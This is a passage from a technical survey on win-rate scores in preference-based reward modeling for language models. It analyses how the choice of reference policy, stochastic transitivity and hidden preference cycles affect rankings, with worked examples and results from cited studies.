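The reference is also easier to change with an explicit score, because a developer only has to average over different opponents. Procaccia and colleagues propose reducing the influence of near-copies on a reward model by giving a response less weight in the loss when many others resemble it. They prove that the fitted reward then ranks responses by their win rates under those weights. In the Paris experiment, this kept the rewards roughly the same with and without the near-copies. The method in effect gives the reward model a new reference,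 but every new set of weights requires another round of training.

One can also estimate win rates from a fitted reward model by averaging σ(r(y) − r(y')) over a sample of responses y'. The estimate is correct if the sample comes from the π the model was trained on, but may be wrong for any other reference. For example, if c is the only opponent, the fitted rewards give a win rate of 0.70, but the true rate is 0.55. A general preference model can represent the true rate because averaging its outputs into a score does not change the pairwise probabilities.

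This advantage depends on the preference model being accurate for the chosen opponents. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model can carry over from one round of training to the next, while a reward model has to be relearned as the policy's responses change. But they add that with limited data, a preference model also depends on the responses it was trained on. If the new reference's responses are very different from those, the comparisons may be unreliable.

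With a pairwise model, however, an explicit score takes far more computation than a reward, because the model must compare every response with many draws from the reference. A developer who has settled on a reference μ can avoid most of this computation by drawing pairs of responses from μ, labeling them with the preference model, and fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to the labels. If the network is flexible enough, its rewards will rank responses in the same order as s_μ, and each reward will take only one run of the network. The developer would have to retrain the reward model if the reference changed.

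## How the choice of reference changes the ranking

A win-rate score is an average over opponents, so changing the mix of opponents can reverse the ranking of two responses. This can happen even without a cycle, as in the earlier example where response a beats both b and c, and b beats c. The scores under four references are as follows.

| Reference | a | b | c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | a, c, b |
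| b only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | a, b, c |
| c only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.50 | b, a, c |
| uniform | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 | b, a, c |

Response a has a higher win rate than b when the reference is a or b, but b has a much higher win rate than a when the reference is c. Under a Bradley-Terry model, every reference would give the same order.

### Where two responses change places

Let μ(a), μ(b) and μ(c) be the weights of the three responses in the reference. Since they add up to 1, the difference between the scores of a and b is

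s_μ(a) − s_μ(b) = 0.1 μ(a) + 0.1 μ(b) − 0.35 μ(c) = 0.1 − 0.45 μ(c).

So a outscores b exactly when c has less than 2/9 of the weight. By the same method, b outscores c unless a has at least 8/9 of the weight. Since a outscores c under every reference, the three orders in the table are the only ones possible, apart from ties.

Suppose c is a mistake that a model makes 30% of the time early in training and 10% of the time later. With the early model as the reference, b leads a by 0.035. With the later model, a leads b by 0.055, although the two responses and the raters' opinions of them haven't changed. A small sample from the early model can also reverse the ranking. In about 20% of samples of nine responses, c appears fewer than two times and a ranks above b. In another 27%, c appears exactly twice and a and b tie.

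For any two responses y and z, the difference splits into two parts:

s_μ(y) − s_μ(z) = [μ(y) + μ(z)] [P(y ≻ z) − 1/2] + Σ μ(v) [P(y ≻ v) − P(z ≻ v)],

where the sum runs over all responses v other than y and z. The first part is the head-to-head result, multiplied by the share of the reference that consists of y and z themselves. If the reference contains nothing else, the head-to-head winner always leads, by P(y ≻ z) − 1/2, whatever the proportions. But when the reference is a policy that writes long texts, the chance that it produces exactly y or z is close to zero. The order then depends almost entirely on how y and z do against other texts.

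### Which responses can come first

No choice of weights puts c first, because a has a better chance than c against every possible opponent. In game theory, this means a strictly dominates c. A mixture of responses can also dominate a response, even if no member of the mixture does so alone.

*Justifiability and Dominance* (Battigalli, 2026) gives an example that applies to win rates if its payoffs are divided by five. Response u beats opponent r1 with probability 0.8 and opponent r2 with probability 0.2, response v does the reverse, and response w beats either one with probability 0.4. Neither u nor v is better than w against both opponents, but a policy that picks u or v with equal probability wins half the time against either, so it dominates w. For any mix of r1 and r2, at least one of u and v scores 0.5 or more, while w scores 0.4.

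If w instead won with probability 0.6, no other response would dominate it. It would still rank second against r1 or r2 alone, but it would rank first whenever r1 made up between one-third and two-thirds of the reference. An all-round response can therefore rank first against a mixed reference even if it doesn't rank first against either component alone.

A response ranks first, possibly tied, under some reference if and only if no mixture of other responses strictly dominates it. The game theorist David Pearce proved this in 1984 for best replies to a belief about an opponent's move. Here the reference takes the place of the belief. Battigalli calls the result the Wald-Pearce Lemma, because the statistician Abraham Wald had found a related theorem in the 1940s.

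If a mixture of responses beats every opponent more often than y does, it also scores higher than y under every reference. The mixture's score is a weighted average of its members' scores, so under each reference at least one member outscores y.

For the other direction, Battigalli uses a game. One player picks a mixture α of responses and the other picks the reference μ. The first player's payoff is the amount by which α outscores y:

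D(α, μ) = P(α ≻ μ) − P(y ≻ μ).

If no mixture dominates y, then for every α there is some opponent that keeps D at or below zero. The second player can therefore always do so when moving second. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem,

max_α min_μ D(α, μ) = min_μ max_α D(α, μ),

so the second player can do equally well when moving first. This means that there is a single reference under which no mixture, and hence no single response, outscores y.

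Pearce's result covers finite sets, which is enough for texts up to a maximum length. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* (Zimper, 2005) extends it to compact sets, which can be infinite. Lecture notes from KTH (2013) also give a version for beliefs that give every option some probability. This version is more relevant when the reference is a language model, since a model normally gives every text some probability. Such a reference can rank y first only if no mixture does at least as well as y against every opponent and better against at least one.

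A developer who could find the dominated responses could reject them before choosing a reference. The choice would still matter for the remaining responses, of which there may be many. In the cycle where each of y1, y2 and y3 beats the next with probability 2/3, no response dominates another, and each ranks first when the reference is the response it beats.

### An equilibrium policy as the reference

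The weights can be derived from the preferences instead of chosen by hand, by using an equilibrium policy as the reference. This is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Swamy and colleagues call it the minimax winner and show that one always exists, even when preferences form a cycle.

When the reference is the equilibrium policy, no response scores above 1/2. If one did, a policy that always gave that response would beat the equilibrium policy, which no policy can do. A reference's own responses always score 1/2 on average, and since none scores higher here, every response that the equilibrium policy uses must score exactly 1/2.

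In the 2/3 cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each response with probability 1/3, and all three score 1/2. If a fourth response lost to each of them with probability 0.9, the policy would never use it, and it would score 0.1. The score then separates the fourth response from the other three but does not rank those three, even though raters favor one response by two to one between any two of the three.

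If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy gives only that response. In the example with a, b and c, this is the first row of the table, where a scores 0.50 and b and c each score lower by the margin of their loss to a. Suk and Agarwal use this choice of weights to turn the search for such a response into a search for the highest weighted Borda score, but they point out that the weights are unknown until the winner is known.

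A tie between responses can be reasonable when raters disagree. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of raters, each with a preference in only one of the three pairs of responses. The first group always prefers y2 to y1, the second y1 to y3 and the third y3 to y2. Suppose the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of raters. Under a uniform reference, y1 scores 0.508, y3 scores 0.500 and y2 scores 0.492, so a policy that maximizes the score always gives y1. If the first group were slightly larger than the others, the policy would always give y2. With the original split, the equilibrium policy gives y1 and y2 35% of the time each and y3 30% of the time, and these shares change gradually as the groups change in size. Munos and colleagues argue that this mix suits a divided population better than a single answer does.

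*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) shows, however, that an equilibrium can jump when the preferences change slightly. For example, suppose we lower only the probability that y3 beats y1 in the 2/3 cycle. At 0.51 there is still a cycle, and all three responses score 1/2. At 0.49, y1 beats both of the others, so the equilibrium policy gives only y1, and the score of y2 drops to 1/3 even though no comparison involving y2 has changed. An estimated preference model can easily be wrong by 0.02, so scores against an equilibrium policy may be unstable.

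Ties at the top can also occur when researchers rate whole models this way. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, rated 17 language models at the equilibrium of a three-player game, in which one player picks a prompt and the other two pick models. Three models tied for first with one definition of equilibrium, but another definition separated them.

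### References that are too weak or too strong

Candidates all win nearly every comparison against a much weaker reference, so their scores bunch near 1. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model holds and two-thirds of raters prefer y to z, so the odds that y beats any given opponent are twice the odds for z. Against a reference as good as z, the scores are 0.50 for z and 0.67 for y. If z beats the reference 99% of the time, z's odds are 99 to 1 and y's are 198 to 1, so the scores are 0.990 and 0.995, and the gap shrinks from 0.167 to 0.005. Against a reference that beats z 99% of the time, the scores are 0.01 and 0.02.

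Such small gaps are hard to measure. If raters cast separate votes on each response, the gap against the evenly matched reference reaches twice its standard error after 68 votes per response. Against the weak reference, this takes about 2,400. A preference model that outputs probabilities avoids the noise of single votes, but its errors near 0.99 may well exceed 0.005. For a response that wins with probability p, a small increase of δ in the log-odds raises the score by about p(1 − p)δ. This is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 and 0.01δ when p is 0.99, so a reference separates candidates best when they beat it about half the time.

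Two of Munos and colleagues' models beat the initial model in 99.0% and 98.2% of comparisons, but the second beat the first 59.8% of the time. A lead in win rate against a reference can therefore mean little when both rates are near 1.

A weak reference policy may occasionally produce a good response, and those few responses can decide the ranking. Suppose 95% of the reference's responses lose to both y and z with near certainty. Against the other 5%, y wins with probability 0.6 and z with probability 0.4. Then y scores about 0.98 and z about 0.97, and the difference comes entirely from that 5%. A sample of 25 reference responses has a 28% chance of containing none of the good ones, in which case y and z tie.

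### A reference outside the candidate set

When the reference is not one of the candidates, it can reverse even a lopsided preference between them. Take a new pair of candidates, a and b, and a single reference response r, with

P(a ≻ r) = 0.8, P(b ≻ r) = 0.7 and P(b ≻ a) = 0.9.

Response a has the higher score, 0.8 against 0.7, although 90% of raters prefer b. These preferences don't form a cycle, since b beats both a and r.

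These figures can arise even when every rater is consistent. This happens if, for example, 70% of raters rank the responses b, a, r, another 20% rank them r, b, a, and the remaining 10% rank them a, r, b. Both candidates beat r in the first group and lose to it in the second, so those groups' preference for b over a doesn't affect the difference between the scores. The difference comes entirely from the last group, which ranks a above r and b below it.

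The same reasoning limits how misleading the score can be. If every rater has a strict and consistent order, a can gain on b only from raters who place the reference response below a and above b, and all of these raters prefer a to b. So a's lead over b cannot exceed the share of raters who prefer a to b, whatever the reference. In this example both are 0.1, so the majority for b is as large as a lead of 0.1 allows. A large majority can prefer b when a's lead is small, but if the lead exceeds 0.5, most raters must prefer a.

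Adding the candidates to the reference helps. If a and b each make up w/2 of the reference and r makes up the rest, b's win rate exceeds a's by 0.5w − 0.1. So b comes first once a and b together make up more than 20% of the reference.

### Whom should a response beat?

Choosing a reference means deciding whose performance counts as the standard, and neither the preference model nor the mathematics settles that.

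If the reference is the **initial model**, the one before training, a response scores well if it improves on the starting point. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) describes a closely related choice, the model that generated the preference data, as particularly convenient. The data already contain comparisons with that model's responses, so the preference model has been trained on the right kind of comparison. The reference also stays fixed during training. But responses get credit for avoiding mistakes the initial model often made, even if the current model no longer makes them. If c is such a mistake, b will keep outscoring a. As training proceeds, the scores also move toward 1 and become less informative.

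When the reference is the **current model**, a response has to beat what users would otherwise get today. Swamy and colleagues sample several responses to a prompt and reward each one for the share of the others it beats. The average score is 1/2 at every stage of training, so the model as a whole can't become better than the reference, but the average also doesn't show whether the model has improved. Responses the model gives more often count for more in the score, so if it usually answers in one style, a response in another style is scored mainly on whether it beats the usual one. Swamy and colleagues train this way to approach the minimax winner, which they favor because it doesn't leave a large group of raters consistently unhappy.

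Munos and colleagues combine the two with a geometric mixture, in which the probability of a response is proportional to

π(y)^(1−β) μ(y)^β,

where π is the current model, μ is the initial model and β is between 0 and 1. Simply drawing from one model or the other would include responses that only one of them tends to produce. The geometric mixture gives such responses little weight and favors those that both models are likely to write.

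**Human-written answers** set a standard that depends on the writers' skill, time and instructions. A score above 1/2 means that raters prefer the response over the human answer more than half the time. That may be the right test for a model meant to do the writers' job. It is less useful for ranking models that already write much better than they did, since the scores bunch near 1. There is often only one human answer per prompt, and it is not among the candidates, so it can reverse preferences as r does above.

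Choosing the proportions of a **mixed pool** of responses from several models is a value judgment. Even equal shares for each model are not neutral, because the result depends on what counts as a separate model. For example, adding a second copy of y3 to a pool of the three responses in the 2/3 cycle raises the score of y2 from 0.50 to 0.54, because y2 beats y3, and lowers the score of y1 to 0.46. Balduzzi and colleagues give a similar example with game-playing programs, in which a duplicate makes one of three evenly matched players look superior.

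Different versions of one model can be partial duplicates. Liu and colleagues found that each of their three top-rated models gained most from comparisons with models of its own family. They suspect that developers choose to release a model partly because it compares well with earlier or smaller ones. Their judge was itself a Gemini model, which may have affected the result. Still, a pool with many models from one family could favor that family's best model. *Poolwise* (2026) found that the make-up of a pool can also affect which responses a developer selects under a related method, which subtracts the pool's average reward.

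Balduzzi and colleagues propose equilibrium weights as a remedy, since copies of a response then share the weight that a single copy would have had. They acknowledge that the user loses control of the weights and may have good reason to disagree with them. A hospital, for instance, might want its reference to include a dangerous mistake that an equilibrium policy would never make, so that responses raters strongly prefer to that mistake get extra credit.

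## Whether the score assumes transitive preferences

Win-rate scores against a fixed reference always give a transitive ranking, because they are numbers. Computing them doesn't require the preferences to be transitive. An assumption is needed only when someone uses the scores in place of head-to-head comparisons, for example by concluding that most raters prefer y to z because y has the higher score. That conclusion holds for every reference only if the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which is a stronger condition than the absence of cycles.

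Suppose preferences form a cycle in which y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each with probability 2/3. If the reference gives y1 and y2 30% of the time each and y3 40% of the time, the scores are 0.517 for y2, 0.500 for y3 and 0.483 for y1. Each score is the response's correct win rate against the reference, but the scores rank y2 first and y1 last even though two-thirds of raters prefer y1 to y2.

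The ranking is guaranteed to be transitive only if every response is scored against the same reference. If each pair of responses has its own reference, the ranking can contain cycles. In the extreme case where the reference for y and z is z itself, z scores 1/2 and y scores P(y ≻ z), so comparing their scores gives the same result as comparing y and z directly.

### Grades of transitivity

Preferences here are probabilities, so transitivity has several versions of different strength. When a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, the conditions below place different requirements on P(a ≻ c).

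| Condition | Requirement for P(a ≻ c) | If P(a ≻ b) = 0.6 and P(b ≻ c) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 1/2 | at least 0.50 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least the smaller of the other two | at least 0.60 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least the larger of the other two | at least 0.90 |
| Bradley-Terry | odds equal to the product of the other two odds | exactly 0.93 |

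Each condition implies the ones above it. The weak form rules out only majority cycles. In the running example, with the same 0.6 and 0.9, P(a ≻ c) is 0.55, so the preferences satisfy the weak form and fail the other three.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes linear stochastic transitivity, a condition between the strong form and Bradley-Terry in strictness. It requires the win probability to be an increasing function of the difference between two scores. Bradley-Terry is the case where that function is logistic.

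Strong stochastic transitivity assumes less than the Bradley-Terry model used in ordinary reward modeling. For example, it holds if 60% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer a to c, but no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce those three rates.

### Why the strong form makes the reference irrelevant

Suppose the strong form holds and y beats z at least half the time. A third response v can be in one of three positions:

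- **Below both.** If z beats v at least half the time, the strong form applies to the chain y, z, v and gives P(y ≻ v) ≥ P(z ≻ v).
- **Above both.** If v beats y more than half the time, the strong form applies to the chain v, y, z and gives P(v ≻ z) ≥ P(v ≻ y). Subtracting both sides from 1 gives P(y ≻ v) ≥ P(z ≻ v).
- **In between.** If y beats v at least half the time and v beats z more than half the time, then P(y ≻ v) ≥ 1/2 > P(z ≻ v).

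In every position, y does at least as well as z against v, and the same is true when the opponent is y or z itself. Averaging over any reference μ therefore gives s_μ(y) ≥ s_μ(z). Ryan (2016) gives this argument for single opponents in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* and credits it to a 1959 paper by Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak.

Under some references, a response can still tie with one it beats head-to-head. In the 60% example, b beats c, but both score 0.4 when the reference contains only a. But if y beats z more than half the time and the reference contains either of them, y scores strictly higher than z.

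The converse also holds, apart from exact ties. Suppose that no two references ever put a pair of responses in opposite orders, and that y beats z more than half the time. With z as the only opponent, y scores P(y ≻ z) and z scores 1/2, so y leads. Then y can't trail z under any other reference, including one that consists only of v, so

P(y ≻ v) ≥ P(z ≻ v).

Now suppose z also beats v more than half the time. The same reasoning for z and v, with y as the only opponent, gives P(z ≻ y) ≥ P(v ≻ y), which is the same as

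P(y ≻ v) ≥ P(y ≻ z).

So P(y ≻ v) is at least as large as both of the other probabilities, as the strong form requires.

An example from Ryan shows why ties are an exception. Response d beats e with probability 3/4 and f with probability 2/3, while e and f tie. The order never reverses, because no reference ranks e above f or either of them above d. But the strong form counts a tie as a win for either side, so it requires d to beat f with probability at least 3/4, and the actual probability is only 2/3. A trained preference model is unlikely to output exact ties, so the exception matters little for such models.

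In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved an equivalence that also covers ties. They used a stricter condition, under which P(a ≻ c) must exceed both of the other probabilities whenever a beats b and b beats c more than half the time. Ryan restates their result and proves that this condition is equivalent to each of the following:

- If a does at least as well as b against one opponent, it does at least as well against every opponent.
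- There is a scale u and a function F such that P(a ≻ b) = F(u(a), u(b)), where F strictly increases with the first number and strictly decreases with the second.

The first statement means that the choice of a single-response reference never matters, and the second means that one number per response determines every preference probability.

Ryan adds a version for the ordinary strong form. For any countable set of options, such as the set of all possible texts, the strong form holds exactly when some scale u agrees with the majority preferences and F may stay flat but never moves in the wrong direction. The win-rate score can serve as u if the reference gives every response some weight. Under the strong form, the scores of two responses therefore determine the probability that one beats the other, but finding F still requires the preference model or more data.

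### Whether real preferences meet the condition

Raters can easily violate the strong form without any cycle. Suppose y and z are good answers in different styles, and y' is a copy of y with an obvious typo. Almost everyone prefers y to y', but the typo hardly affects a choice between styles:

P(y ≻ y') = 0.95, P(y' ≻ z) = 0.51 and P(y ≻ z) = 0.53.

The strong form would require the last figure to be at least 0.95. With y as the reference, y' scores 0.05 and z scores 0.47, so z leads by a wide margin even though raters slightly prefer y'. For y' to outscore z, y must make up less than about 2.3% of the reference. These preferences satisfy the moderate form, so that condition isn't enough to justify replacing a head-to-head vote with scores. Experiments on human choice have found many cases like this.

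Language models violate the strong form too. Chawla and colleagues tested it on models' repeated choices and found significant violations for every combination of model and dataset. On a dataset based on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom to sacrifice in an accident, gpt-oss-20b violated even the weak form. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

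Violations also occur when people compare whole models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found two examples in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Votes among RWKV-4-Raven-14B, alpaca-13b and dolly-v2-12b violate the strong form, and votes among RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy violate the weak form as well. These are small, early models, and anyone who searches through enough triples will find some violations by chance.

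Other evidence from the same site suggests that cycles matter little at this level. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that models able to represent cycles predict held-out votes from the site almost no better than models that cannot. The paper also finds that the Bradley-Terry odds fail for similar models, much as they do for the two near-copies in the typo example.

*Transitivity of preferences*, a review that reconsiders data from more than 20 studies of people and animals, points out that even a violation of the weak form doesn't imply that any individual has intransitive preferences. For example, the three raters whose majority votes form a cycle are each consistent. Whether the intransitivity comes from individual raters or from pooling their votes doesn't affect the win-rate score, because a general preference model contains only the pooled probabilities.

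### The score as a least-squares fit

If the strong form fails, the scores discard information about the pairs. To see what they discard, define the margin of y over z as M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − 1/2. Then look for numbers f whose differences come as close as possible to the margins, by minimizing

Σ μ(y) μ(z) [M(y, z) − (f(y) − f(z))]²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses and μ weights each pair by how often the reference would produce it. Setting the derivative with respect to f(y) to zero gives

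Σ μ(z) [M(y, z) − f(y) + f(z)] = 0,

where the sum runs over z. The average of M(y, z) over the reference is s_μ(y) − 1/2. So f(y) equals s_μ(y) plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the differences. The win-rate score is therefore the best single-number summary of the margins, in the least-squares sense, for pairs that the reference produces.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, study this kind of fit with any weights on the pairs. They show that the solution is the Borda count when all pairs have equal weight, and that it extends the Borda count to data with missing comparisons. Their method uses Hodge theory, a branch of geometry, to split a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that circulates.

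Call the part that the scores miss the remainder, R. Every preference probability then has an exact decomposition:

P(y ≻ z) = 1/2 + s_μ(y) − s_μ(z) + R(y, z).

For each response y, the average of R(y, z) over the reference is zero, so whatever y gains over its predicted results against some opponents, it loses against others. Jiang and colleagues compare such a remainder to a flow with no source or drain, which can only run in loops, and in this sense the remainder is purely cyclic.

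The running example, with a uniform reference and scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.35, splits as follows.

| Pair | True margin | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| b over c | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| c over a | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.15 |

The remainder is a circular flow of 0.15 from a to b to c and back to a. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the total of the squared margins, 0.1725. The scores account for 0.105 of this total and miss the other 0.0675, or about 39%, even though the majority preferences are transitive.

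A different reference changes the split. If a and b each make up 45% of the reference and c only 10%, the scores rank a first, in agreement with the head-to-head votes, but the remainder's share of the weighted squares rises to 44%. A large remainder therefore shows that differences between scores predict the pairwise preferences poorly, but the order may still be right.

The fit covers only pairs of responses that the reference can produce. A reference with a single response has no pairs to fit, and the remainder between two candidates outside the reference can be very large. In the earlier example, a scores 0.8 and b scores 0.7 against a single opponent, but 90% of raters prefer b to a. The score difference is 0.1 in favor of a, and the remainder is −0.5.

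### Hidden cycles

The scores, including all three in the running example, do not depend on the strength of the circular flow.

| Circular flow | P(a ≻ b) | P(b ≻ c) | P(a ≻ c) | Head-to-head result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 | b, a, c |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 | a, b, c |
| 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.48 | a cycle |

When the flow is below 0.05, the head-to-head votes agree with the scores. Between 0.05 and 0.20, the flow reverses the narrow result between a and b but not the one between a and c. Above 0.20, c beats a and a majority cycle appears.

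Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, calls a majority cycle "overt" and the kind in the middle row "hidden". He attributes any difference between the order by Borda score and a transitive majority order to hidden cycles. Having no hidden cycles is a much stronger condition than having no overt ones, because it requires the margins to be proportional to the differences between Borda scores.

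Zwicker also shows why the scores are easy to compute. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' pairwise preferences, and finding that ranking is computationally hard in general. The difficulty comes entirely from the cyclic part of those preferences, without which Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking as the Borda count.

Counting overt cycles will miss hidden ones, and the running example would add nothing to such a count. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports how often a language model judge's pairwise verdicts on three answers formed a cycle. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A low rate suggests that a judge usually orders three answers consistently, but it doesn't show that win-rate scores would give the same order.

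A statistical test can detect the cyclic part. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) test whether a set of scores can explain the average margins. If the test rejects the scores, they conclude that the cyclic part isn't zero and that the preferences are likely, though not certain, to be intransitive. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) represents the cyclic part as a combination of three-way cycles. Singh and Davidov recommend using as few of these cycles as possible, which can show a developer the responses that produce the cyclic part.

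According to *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026), the margins between 16 responses have 120 dimensions. Scores can describe only 15 of them, and the other 105 belong to the cyclic part. How much of this cyclic part appears in real preferences is an empirical question.

Dong and colleagues link the remainder to a reward model's loss. They add up the log-odds around each triple and prove a lower bound on the loss that grows with the square of this sum. The bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than the true preferences. The running example has a larger sum (2.40) than the 2/3 cycle (2.08), even though it contains no overt cycle.

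### Models that keep both parts

Instead of discarding the cyclic part, a preference model can store it separately. The hybrid reward-cyclic model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* computes the log-odds that y beats z as

r(y) − r(z) + c(y, z),

where r is an ordinary reward and c is a cyclic term that uses the vector design of Zhang and colleagues. A single language model produces three outputs. One is the reward, which the designers clip to a fixed range, and another is a vector of length 1 for the response. The third depends only on the prompt and sets how strongly the cyclic term counts. Training fits all three together to ordinary preference data, and scoring a response takes one run of the language model.

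The model includes a separate reward because vectors alone cannot always represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. With two coordinates, a response beats those whose vectors lie within 180 degrees on one side of its own. The vectors of a cycle go all the way round the circle, so no response can have all of them on one side. More coordinates can make room for such a response, but the paper proves that for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle cannot be represented together with a response that beats all its members. A high enough reward solves the problem because the cyclic term has an upper limit, but the clipping range must be wide enough to allow that reward.

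In the paper's theory, the transitive part is a response's average log-odds against a uniform population, which is the mean log-odds score with a uniform reference. The reward output equals this score, up to a constant, only if the vectors average to zero. In a trained model based on Gemma-2B, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), a vector of length 0.53 out of a possible 1, so the cyclic term contributed to the ranking. To get the mean log-odds score from such a model, one has to take the reward and add the average of c(y, z) over the reference.

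The designers tested the model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the main task is to pick the best of four responses. The table shows each design's average accuracy at its best vector size.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Vectors only | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The gains are small, and some may come from chance or minor design choices. When the designers removed the unit-length constraint from a larger version of the 8-billion-parameter hybrid, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.3%, higher than any full hybrid in the table. The paper highlights the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers, but the reported scores on those questions are all multiples of 1/102, which suggests the hybrid led by a single question.

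The hybrid had a clearer advantage on artificial data with a known structure. For each prompt, three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat all of them. The models first learned to recognize the fourth response, which raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage sooner than a vectors-only model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. A vectors-only model with two coordinates never learned the cycle.

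The designers also used the hybrid to train a policy, changing the weights of its two parts each round. In round t, they multiplied the reward part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part had no weight in the first round and 42% of its normal weight in the third. With the Gemma-2B preference model, the policy reached a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which GPT-4 judges the responses. Policies trained with constant weights reached 42.1% with the vectors-only model and 40.9% with Bradley-Terry.

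On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, the changing weights raised the hybrid's own win rate by 1.75 points, to 44.75%, so some of the improvement came from holding back the cyclic part. But with the 8-billion-parameter preference model, constant weights did better in the second round on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations.

### Reporting the remainder beside the score

Jiang and colleagues argue that a ranking is incomplete without a "certificate of reliability", and they propose the size of the remainder. Anyone who publishes win-rate scores could do the same. For a reference μ, the share of the squared margins that the scores miss is

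1 − 2 Var(s_μ(y)) / E[M(y, z)²],

where y and z are independent draws from μ. In the running example, the variance of the scores is 0.0117 and the mean squared margin is 0.0383, which gives the 39% above. With a sample of reference responses, this requires comparing every pair in the sample, in addition to comparing the candidates with the sample.

The largest remainder is more useful than the share for decisions about particular pairs. If two scores differ by more than the largest remainder, the response with the higher score must also win the head-to-head vote. In the example, the largest remainder is 0.15, so this guarantee covers a and c, whose scores differ by 0.20, and b and c, whose scores differ by 0.25. It doesn't cover a and b, whose scores differ by only 0.05.

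The remainder can be nonzero even when every reference gives the same order. If all raters agree on the order of three responses, every margin is 0.5, but the gap between the first and last scores has to equal the sum of the two smaller gaps, so no scores can fit all three margins. The remainder's share is 11% in this case, rises to 29% for 16 responses, and approaches one-third as the number of responses grows.

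Using log-odds instead of probabilities avoids part of this problem, because the remainder is then zero for any Bradley-Terry model. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses this scale and models preferences as the usual difference in strengths plus a cyclic term. But near-certain preferences can dominate the result, as they can with the mean log-odds score. In the running example, the share is 38% with log-odds, so the choice of scale hardly matters.

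The remainder is harder to interpret when verdicts are yes-or-no. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) treats a measure based on the number of circular triples as a summary of the total cyclic part. But Jiang and colleagues point out that if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the sum around a triple has an absolute value of 3 if the triple is a cycle and 1 if its order is consistent. The sum is never zero, so verdicts with no cycles still leave a remainder.

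Sampling noise also inflates the remainder, because random errors spread over all dimensions, most of which belong to the cyclic part. Suppose there are 16 responses, 25 people vote on each pair, and the true split is 60 to 40 for every pair. The true squared margins total 1.2, and noise adds about 1.0 to the squared remainder. One has to subtract the expected noise contribution before drawing conclusions. In the three-response example, 25 votes per pair would give the circular flow of 0.15 a standard error of about 0.05.

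Researchers disagree about how much of the cyclic part is noise. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) found cycles in up to 6.7% of samples even with leading language model judges. It attributes these cycles mainly to random errors and removes the comparisons that cause them. Chawla and colleagues concluded that sampling noise can't explain the structure of the inconsistencies in language models' choices. A developer can check by estimating the cyclic part twice, using separate sets of votes or separate runs of the judge. Real cycles will recur in the second estimate, but most random errors won't. A judge's systematic errors will also recur, so finding them requires comparing its choices with human votes.

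## When the top-scoring response loses a head-to-head vote

In the running example with a uniform reference, response b has the highest score, 0.60 compared with 0.55 for a. But 60% of raters prefer a to b, and 55% prefer a to c. Response a is therefore a Condorcet winner, meaning it wins every head-to-head comparison by majority, yet choosing by score selects b. This is an old objection to the Borda count, and it applies to any method that ranks responses by win rate, including a Bradley-Terry reward model.

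### The case for the majority's choice

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example, in which five people rank three colors. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. With two points for first place and one for second, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people put blue first.

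One proposal is to replace reward-based training with a rule from voting theory called a maximal lottery. This is the same as the equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time, so it always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one.

To test this, Maura-Rivero and colleagues used 2,048 simulated comparisons to train copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favorite color. With the five people's preferences, the copy trained on a reward answered "red" almost every time. The copy trained by the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, which approximates a maximal lottery, almost always answered "blue". When the simulated preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the self-play copy named each color about a third of the time, while the reward-trained copy settled on green, which had no more support than red or blue. The experiment confirms that the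 theory's predictions hold for trained networks, but with one prompt and three possible answers, it can't show how often the two methods disagree on real responses.
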